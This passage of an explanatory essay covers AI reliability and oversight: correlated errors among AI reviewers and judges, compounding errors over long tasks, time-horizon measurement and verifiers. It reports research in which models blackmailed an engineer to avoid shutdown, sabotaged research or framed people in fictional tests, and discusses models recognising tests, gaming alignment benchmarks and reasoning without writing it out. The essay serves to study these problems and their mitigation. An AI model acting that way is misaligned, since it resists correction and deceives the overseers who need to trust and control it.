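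With only four in 481 million, a random sample of 141,000 transcripts would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of including any of them, so knowing where to look helped enormously. But a targeted search misses anything its filter excludes. Anthropic first relied on a search by an AI agent because it had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and reading the others more carefully wouldn't have helped. The second search could also have missed a serious incident that left no sign of internet access.

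At three minutes each, people would have needed 460,000 hours, or about 230 working years, to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so it is understandable that Anthropic gave the job to Claude. But the incidents involved Claude models, so the reviewer may have shared some of their blind spots.

### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If they miss exactly the same errors, they will still miss 10% together, and the second reviewer will catch nothing that the first missed. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each reviewer's misses are errors no reviewer can see and the other half are independent.

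| Errors missed out of 1,000 | 1 reviewer | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Half of the misses shared | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| All of the misses shared | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The middle row has an error floor of 50, which is the number of errors these particular reviewers cannot see. A second reviewer is well worth having, but a third catches only two or three more errors and a tenth would catch almost none. A different kind of reviewer could still catch some of the remaining 50.

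To find out which row AI reviewers are in, researchers have to separate shared mistakes from agreement that would occur anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance and both wrong on 1%, so 82% agreement is no sign of similarity. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

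*k* is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. The two reviewers in the middle row agree on about 905 of the 1,000 errors, so their *k* is (0.905 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.47.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version, CAPA, counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same wrong answer. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 count as nearly alike even though their top choices differ. When they applied CAPA to leading models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

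### AI reviewers that miss the same things

AI reviewers also favor models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found this when they had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether written answers to 8,707 difficult questions were right. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

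The average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. Some of this is to be expected, because a good judge resembles a good model and should give it high marks. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, which is still substantial. In the Qwen and Llama families, the largest judges were less biased than the smallest, so a better reviewer does help.

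Later studies have mostly confirmed the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. The paper adds that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may choose those more often. Models could therefore share more mistakes because they have stopped making obvious errors and only the plausible ones are left. That would be a less worrying cause, but it wouldn't help the airline, because its AI reviewer would still tend to accept the same wrong fares as its agent.

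Switching to a different type of reviewer didn't help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which score work against a written list of criteria more cheaply and quickly. The maker of Jev, one of the decision models, warns that it may read negations and the scope of a criterion too literally. Language models warned about both problems still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Each company's more expensive models also shared these errors, and consulting a second judge helped little.

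The judges in that study also agreed with each other more than with the human raters, but the judges may not always have been at fault. The raters may have followed unwritten conventions, and on some items they disagreed among themselves. If the airline's clerks always waive the fee for a bereaved passenger but the rules don't mention it, every AI reviewer will mark the waiver as a mistake. Adding the waiver to the rules would correct all of them.

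Agreement between two AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) exposes some false agreement without an answer key by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. A reviewer that accepts both "this ticket is refundable" and "this ticket is not refundable" must be wrong about one of them. A reviewer that is consistently wrong would still pass this check. The study also used probes, simple programs that try to read a model's judgment from its internal activity. The probes' errors were at least as correlated across models as the errors in the models' written answers, so looking inside two models does not necessarily provide two independent judgments.

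Human reviewers may not be independent of one another either. Two clerks who learned the fare rules from the same manual probably share its mistakes. An AI and a clerk might review better together than two AIs or two clerks, but these studies of AI judges don't establish that.

### Training on answers and training on reasons

Once reviewers find a failure, the obvious response is to train the model on many similar cases. Anthropic tried this after fictional tests in which models from across the industry, given access to a company's email, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the behavior in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats where the model had no tools.

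The team trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
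| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do almost exactly what the tests tempted it to do removed only a third of the misbehavior. For the third row, the researchers told Claude to think carefully about ethics and honesty while it wrote the examples, then deleted that instruction before training. These examples showed the same good conduct but also gave reasons for it.

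The last row is the most surprising, because the training barely resembles the tests. In the training, Claude advises a person who describes a difficult situation, but never faces the dilemma itself or has any tools to act with. This training worked as well as 28 times as much training on near-copies of the tests.

The model trained on advice also did best in separate automated audits, which cover many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on near-copies improved the scores on those three tests but not on the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies can make matters worse in one respect, because the test no longer works as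 a warning sign while most of the underlying problem remains.

The airline could make the same mistake with gift-card refunds. If it trained the agent on thousands of correct ones, the error rate on its gift-card test could drop to zero without showing whether the agent now understands refunds in general.

The advice had to be good. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the reviewer mattered too. When the team chose examples using the preference model that normally scored Claude's answers, the result was worse than the 15% in the table. The team thinks this preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such a situation.

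Another indirect method, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, most experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the team doesn't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

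Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, sounds less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was explaining the team's priorities, not reporting an experiment, so the remark doesn't overturn Kutasov's results. But it suggests that, seven months later, training at Anthropic still usually didn't carry over as well as the advice did.

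### How much an outside review could confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

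METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

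If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve. An airline whose agent can't pay out more than $50 loses little on a bad refund, even if nobody reads the conversations. Raising the limit to $5,000 would remove that protection, and the airline would need to know how good its reviewers are.

Better test scores wouldn't be conclusive. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Anthropic concedes in its report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

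Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning is also getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reviewer who reads everything a model writes will still miss the reasoning it doesn't write out. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team is trying to monitor models' internal activity directly.

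### More oversight or a different kind

In a rough comparison of Kutasov's figures, adding reasons to the examples cut misbehavior fivefold, from 15% to 3%, with about the same amount of training. Nearly tripling the number of examples then cut it threefold, to 1%. Adding examples worked surprisingly well on tests that resembled them, much better than the airline's formula would predict, although two rounded numbers are weak evidence for any scaling law. The advice data achieved the same result with a small fraction of the training, and only the advice data clearly helped outside those tests. In this case, at least, most of the gain came from a different kind of oversight.

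The search for cybersecurity incidents supports the same conclusion. Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering records for an outsider, when it noticed some that its own search had missed. It then searched about 3,400 times as many transcripts as before and found nothing else as serious. The result was reassuring, which made the search worthwhile, but it gave the company no new failure to learn from.

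People were still involved in both cases. In Kutasov's experiments, people wrote the principles and designed the training, while Claude produced and corrected the examples. A page of principles can influence millions of answers, whereas a reviewer's mark on one conversation may influence only a few similar ones. But a mistake in the principles, or in Claude's reading of them, affects just as many answers.

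Anthropic has since given Claude some of the design work as well. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on one type of failure at a time, including deception and privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten types it worked on, without making the models less capable. The fixes improved scores on the benchmarks Claude was targeting, just as training on near-copies of the blackmail test improved scores on that test. A more demanding test is whether they also improve results on audits Claude wasn't targeting.

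## Long tasks and accumulating errors

A fix for one type of failure also makes each step of a longer job slightly safer, and over many steps the difference can be large. Suppose a rebooking takes the airline's agent 20 steps, such as finding the booking, reading the fare rules and searching for seats. Step accuracy, *p*, is the probability of getting one step right. If *p* is the same for every step, mistakes are independent and the agent never repairs one, then

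success after *n* steps = *p*^*n*

To find the longest task the agent completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*n* equal to *s* and take logarithms. That gives *n* × ln *p* = ln *s*, so

horizon length = ln *s* / ln *p*

At a step accuracy of 99%, the agent completes about 69 steps half the time (−0.693 / −0.01005). At 99.9% it completes about 693.

| Step accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
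| Rebookings of 20 steps completed | 12% | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Steps completed half the time | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| Steps completed 99% of the time | under 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, yet it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic against the claim that scaling is no longer worth the money. The horizon can keep doubling while step accuracy improves by less and less. A rise from 99% to 99.5% extends it from 69 steps to 138, and a further rise to 99.75% extends it to 277.

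Returns still diminish. Under the airline's formula, ten times the data halves the failures per step and so doubles the horizon, but the next doubling takes ten times as much data again. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay people for their time, which suggests that long tasks are worth a lot. The formula also implies that if the error rate per step can't fall below some level, the horizon can't grow past a fixed length. If one step in 1,000 goes wrong whatever the developer spends, the longest task the agent can complete half the time will never exceed 693 steps.

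### Keeping a running total

An agent can fail a long task because its plan is bad, because it lacks a fact, or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan with all the facts. Sinha and colleagues isolated the third kind of failure by supplying the plan and the facts. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

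Five of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. If accuracy were the same at every step, it would have to be about 95% to produce that result. First-turn accuracy was well above that, so accuracy must have fallen in later turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains from size didn't appear to shrink, although no family had more than four sizes. The larger models can't have done better by knowing more, since the list contained all the knowledge the task required.

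The drop in accuracy in later turns could come from the length of the conversation, from the model's own earlier mistakes, or from both. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still below its starting level, but this drop shrank with model size and had nearly gone in models with more than 200 billion parameters. When some of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, and size alone did not prevent that. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from pre-training, because the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

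Reasoning before answering did stop earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation.

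Some simpler remedies worked poorly. Telling models to recheck their total each turn helped the Gemma models early on, but the rechecking used up the space available for text, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped. Hiding all but the most recent turns did help, but a running total is unusually suited to this because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An airline agent that could see only its last few messages might miss a passenger's earlier request for a window seat.

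The team also measured how many additions leading models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, the formula gives a step accuracy of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and about 99.8% for Gemini, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points went with an eighteenfold difference in length.

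A spreadsheet could do the same sums without error, and real tasks offer more ways to go wrong and to recover. The team read other researchers' notes on failed agents and estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. These figures are rough because which step was wrong on such tasks is often a matter of opinion.

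### Weak reasoning or faulty execution

Shojaee and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models only appear to think, because they eventually fail as a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models follow the correct plan for many steps before they fail, so they must have the plan and make mistakes in carrying it out.

Slips alone can look like a sudden loss of understanding. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, the shortest solution for *d* discs takes 2^*d* − 1 moves. A player who gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 7 discs (127 moves) 88% of the time, 10 discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and 13 discs (8,191 moves) about three times in 10,000. The rule for solving the puzzle and the player's accuracy on each move stay the same throughout.

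Still, the reply doesn't settle whether the models failed at reasoning or at execution. A model that gets the first 100 moves right may know the general rule, or it may be repeating a sequence it has often seen. The running-total experiment proves that execution can fail on its own, but not that this is what happened in the puzzles. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, because the ability to apply a rule 1,000 times could reasonably count as part of reasoning. Asking the model for a program that solves the puzzle would be a more useful test. A model that knows the rule but makes mistakes when applying it should be able to write the program, and a computer could then carry out the moves without those mistakes.

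There is also evidence that a longer task makes errors more likely from the start. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026; not the Zhao of the letter-string experiments) gave two open reasoning models a short task and a version with twice as many steps, all of which a program could check. In all four experiments, accuracy on the same first steps was lower in the longer version. Accumulated errors can't explain this, since the extra steps came afterwards. Zhao estimates that the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read before starting. The airline's agent might therefore do worse on the first flight of a family's six-flight itinerary than if the family had booked only that flight.

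### Ord's half-life model

Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it. The AI usually takes much less time than a person.

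Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time. If *T* is the 50% horizon, then

success on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

This is the simple model with minutes in place of steps, and it has the same form as radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that can do a day's work half the time would get through two days' work only a quarter of the time, because it would have to succeed on both days. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

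Ord thought the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable number. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing one means failing the whole task, and that AI agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%.

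Agents turned out to depart from the constant rate too. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, where the half-life model predicts about three times. Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

success = e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

Here *λ* sets the overall scale, and the exponent *k* sets how the risk changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that this analysis had overturned the constant rate.

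The change matters most at the extremes. These are the predictions for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | 99% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task, constant risk (*k* = 1) | 35 minutes | 13 hours | 40 hours | 93 hours |
| Longest task, falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | 2 minutes | 6 hours | 40 hours | 163 hours |

METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result. An airline that needs 99% reliability therefore can't use a horizon chart to find out how long a task an AI system can handle.

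### Does the risk really fall?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve with a *k* of 0.6 even if the agent doesn't get safer as it works. Suppose half of the airline's requests carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. At the start the average risk is 5.5% per minute. After half an hour the agent has failed on nearly all the hard requests, so most of those still running are easy and the average has dropped to about 1.5%, even though the risk for each request hasn't changed.

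Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that better data of the same kind can't rule it out, because the types of curve that METR and Hamilton use are all compatible with a risk that *rises* during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If tasks of the same length were all equally hard, runs of the same task would agree no more often than by chance. Zhao notes that in about 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. For example, METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

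The number of minutes a task takes a human may also be the wrong unit for measuring its length for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model in which every minute adds the same risk of failure doesn't fit that pattern.

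### Hard decisions and repaired mistakes

In 2023 Yann LeCun presented the pessimistic case on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time, each depending on those before it. If every token has an independent chance of being wrong, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain an error. At one error per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 2,000 tokens would be free of errors only 14% of the time.

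Arbuzov and colleagues object that errors aren't spread evenly over tokens. Most tokens are nearly certain once the context is clear, and by their account only 5–10% depend on anything far back in the text. Even among those, errors are concentrated in a few hard decisions. Suppose the same 2,000 tokens contain five such decisions, each with a 2% chance of error, and the rest are safe. The answer will be right about 90% of the time (0.98^5), and an answer four times as long is just as likely to be right if it involves the same five decisions.

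If the number of hard decisions grows in proportion to a task's length, though, errors compound with each decision instead of each token, and Arbuzov and colleagues accept that such tasks remain hard. A long letter explaining one refund may contain a single hard decision, while rebooking a group of 40 passengers could involve one for each passenger.

The other doubtful assumption is that every mistake is fatal. If an agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, the failure rate per step becomes (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*). An agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine out of ten mistakes gets as far as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none, about 693 steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined 63 failed runs and found that a newer model was much better than an early version of GPT-4 at changing its approach after a failure. Agents still struggled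 when they had to look for information themselves or got no clear feedback on whether an action had worked, since they can't repair mistakes they have no way of noticing.

### How long the tasks are now

METR's updated measurements appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025 the best 50% horizon was 59 minutes. On the half-life model, each extra nine of reliability at a fixed task length takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon. That was about two years at the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, and is about one year at the recent pace, provided that the 99% horizon grows as fast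 as the 50% horizon. METR expects that it does but can't yet measure it.

The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. Before the November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92.

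A much larger discrepancy appears on real work. METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR itself says that most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI inside their own companies. One such forecast puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours for the start of September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

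If the extrapolation were right about the effect of length, an agent that completes 80% of 27-hour tasks should complete about 99% of 12-minute ones. OpenAI's agents apparently complete 80% of the 12-minute tasks, so perhaps 19 out of 20 failures on them come from something other than length. The agent may lack background that every employee has, or its instructions may have been unclear. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. So when an agent fails a long real task, length isn't necessarily the cause.

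Results also vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents are speeding up the company's own research. Citing it, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail on 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

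### Eight tries and eight in a row

An agent that fails now and then can still give dependable results if something catches the failures. Suppose it has a probability *p* of getting a request right, independently on each try, and a perfect verifier recognises every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The system fails only if all *k* tries fail, so

success within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

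If an airline's AI agent handles each request correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no verifier checks its work, the probability that it handles *k* requests in a row correctly is only *p*^*k*. For *p* = 0.9, that probability falls from 90% for one request to about 35% for ten.

| *k* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in *k* tries | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.999999% |
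| *k* successes in a row | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |

With eight tries at each request and a perfect verifier, the agent fails once in 100 million requests. With one try at each, it completes eight requests in a row less than half the time. Each extra try cuts the failure rate tenfold and requires at most one more run of the agent, while under the airline's formula the same cut from data alone takes 2,000 times as much data.

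An agent can finish a long task in far fewer steps if a verifier checks each step instead of only the final result. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the verifier checks only the final result, the agent would need about 23,000 full attempts on average to succeed. Checking every step lets the agent redo just the step that went wrong, so the task takes about 1,010 steps in total.

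These numbers hold only if attempts are independent, and real agents' attempts often aren't. Suppose that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the two-hour tasks where its results are mixed. Its overall success rate on two-hour tasks is 50%, and if attempts were independent, eight attempts and a perfect verifier would raise this to 99.6%. In fact they would raise it only to about 67%, because extra attempts don't help on tasks that the model always fails. However, its successes are also concentrated on particular tasks, which makes it more consistent. It would succeed on all eight attempts at about a third of the tasks, compared with 0.4% if attempts were independent.

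Perfect verifiers are rare as well. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also lets through a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. The accepted answer is then right with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If the agent solves a problem 90% of the time (*p*) and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers (*f*), 99.9% of accepted answers are right. If the agent solves the problem only 1% of the time, only about half of the answers the same verifier accepts are right. More tries don't help, because the verifier is now the limit. The verifier therefore has to be stricter on problems the agent solves less often.

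### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics can have such a verifier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 is 17 million lines of Lean. If a writer made one random mistake per million lines on average and never corrected any, the chance that 17 million lines contained no mistake would be e^(−17), or about one in 24 million. On LeCun's assumptions, a language model would be very unlikely to write a correct proof of that length.

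Lean keeps errors from accumulating because it rejects any step that doesn't follow from what came before. Claude has to retry a rejected step, and the finished proof contains only steps that have passed. Claude could therefore be wrong thousands of times along the way without making the result any less certain. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a later version of just 76,000 lines.

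Lean's checking provides the certainty, so nobody has to trust Claude or Alpöge, or read 17 million lines. But the checking doesn't produce the discovery. If Claude and Alpöge had had no chance of finding the right ideas, Lean would have gone on rejecting their attempts forever. Alpöge's guidance presumably raised that chance a good deal.

People still had to make sure that the theorem Lean checked was the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar but easier statement. In this case the statement takes only a few lines, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since 1859.

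### When a check doesn't help

Few jobs have a goal that clear. A refund can follow the fare rules and pass the check on every retry even though the passenger wanted a later flight. METR had the same problem when it added tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Producing eight designs instead of one wouldn't have helped unless someone could pick out a good one, and the only verifiers here were human experts, whose review is expensive and has blind spots.

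An unclear goal can also make retries harmful rather than just useless. If the verifier is only a proxy, such as a predicted customer rating, keeping the highest-scoring of many tries favours those the proxy overrates, as Gao and colleagues found for best-of-*n* selection.

Some mistakes can't be undone, even when the goal is clear. A failed proof attempt does no damage, but an agent that cancels the wrong booking on a full flight may lose the seat to another passenger before any check runs. An agent with *p* = 0.9 that retries until it succeeds makes, on average, 0.11 failed attempts per request. At 1,000 requests a day, that is about 111 wrong actions, each affecting a customer. When actions can't be undone, the chance of handling *k* requests without a wrong action is *p*^*k*, however good the verifier is at spotting mistakes afterwards.

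The airline can get some of the benefit back by checking the plan before the agent acts. The agent could write out the whole rebooking, have a program compare it with the fare rules, put a temporary hold on the new seat and cancel the old one last. If only one of the 20 steps is irreversible, a member of staff might approve just that step. But a check like this can only compare the plan with the data in the airline's systems, so if the passenger gave the agent the wrong date, the plan will pass and the agent will cancel the wrong flight.

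## How to tell the explanations apart

When an agent cancels the wrong flight, someone reading the conversation may see that the agent skipped a check, but not whether the check would have prevented the cancellation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labels assigned to finished conversations can't separate a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. For instance, one catalogue they discuss lists poor checking as a type of failure, but poor checking is also common in runs that succeed.

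To find a cause, the airline has to change one thing, rerun the requests and count the failures. It can do this on a copy of its booking system, so that wrong cancellations don't affect customers. It should rerun all 1,000 requests, not only the 100 that failed. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every request. If the airline changed nothing and reran the 100 failures, about 90 would succeed, so even a useless fix would seem to work. Rerunning the other 900 would reveal about 90 new failures. Fixes can also cause failures, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts rescues (wrong answers that become right) separately from regressions (right answers that become wrong).

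### Correct the answer key

If noise explains a failure, correcting the answer key or repairing the test should make the failure disappear, even though the agent's answer stays the same. If independent experts confirm the key, a wrong label isn't the explanation.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task and the grader rejected it. In another 4.7% the task was broken. For example, one task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to 22% on two others. The team didn't check any recorded passes.

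*ProbeAgent* (2026) reports far fewer false failures. Of 940 failures, 3.1% came from the test software and 95% were real. Yet when the researchers checked 20 of their tasks by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or a formatting requirement that the instructions didn't make clear. Both results can be true because an agent can fail a faulty task through its own mistake. Wang and colleagues still count such a task as faulty. The airline should therefore record errors in the answer key separately from errors in the agent's answer, since correcting the key won't turn every such failure into a success.

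### Repeat the request

If random variation explains the failures, the same agent should sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the same request, so failing every time counts against it. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that each tried 108 tasks three times. Of the model-task pairs, 12.5% always succeeded, 65.0% always failed and 22.5% had mixed results. By those counts, about 85% of all failed runs came from pairs that never succeeded. Three attempts are too few to be sure, because a model with a 20% chance of success on a task fails all three about half the time. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent tried 150 tasks eight times each. It always succeeded on 77 and never on 28, and those 28 account for nearly three fifths of its failed runs.

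A majority vote is a stricter test than repetition. The agent drafts several plans, and the system carries out the one that most of them agree on. Voting helps if each draft is usually right. But if the agent gets a request right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, a vote among five drafts lowers its success rate to 32%. Repeated runs give varying results in both cases, so repetition alone can't tell them apart.

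The accuracy of voting depends as much on whether the wrong answers agree as on how many there are. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong responses, in which voting is right 20.5% of the time if they all agree and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that voting cut one model's score for checking altered mathematical solutions from 76% to 32%, apparently by making a consistent misjudgment more stable.

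Researchers sometimes infer too much from repeated failure. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage work, used two sets of documents for each question and compared

risk ratio = P(second wrong, given first wrong) / P(second wrong, given first right)

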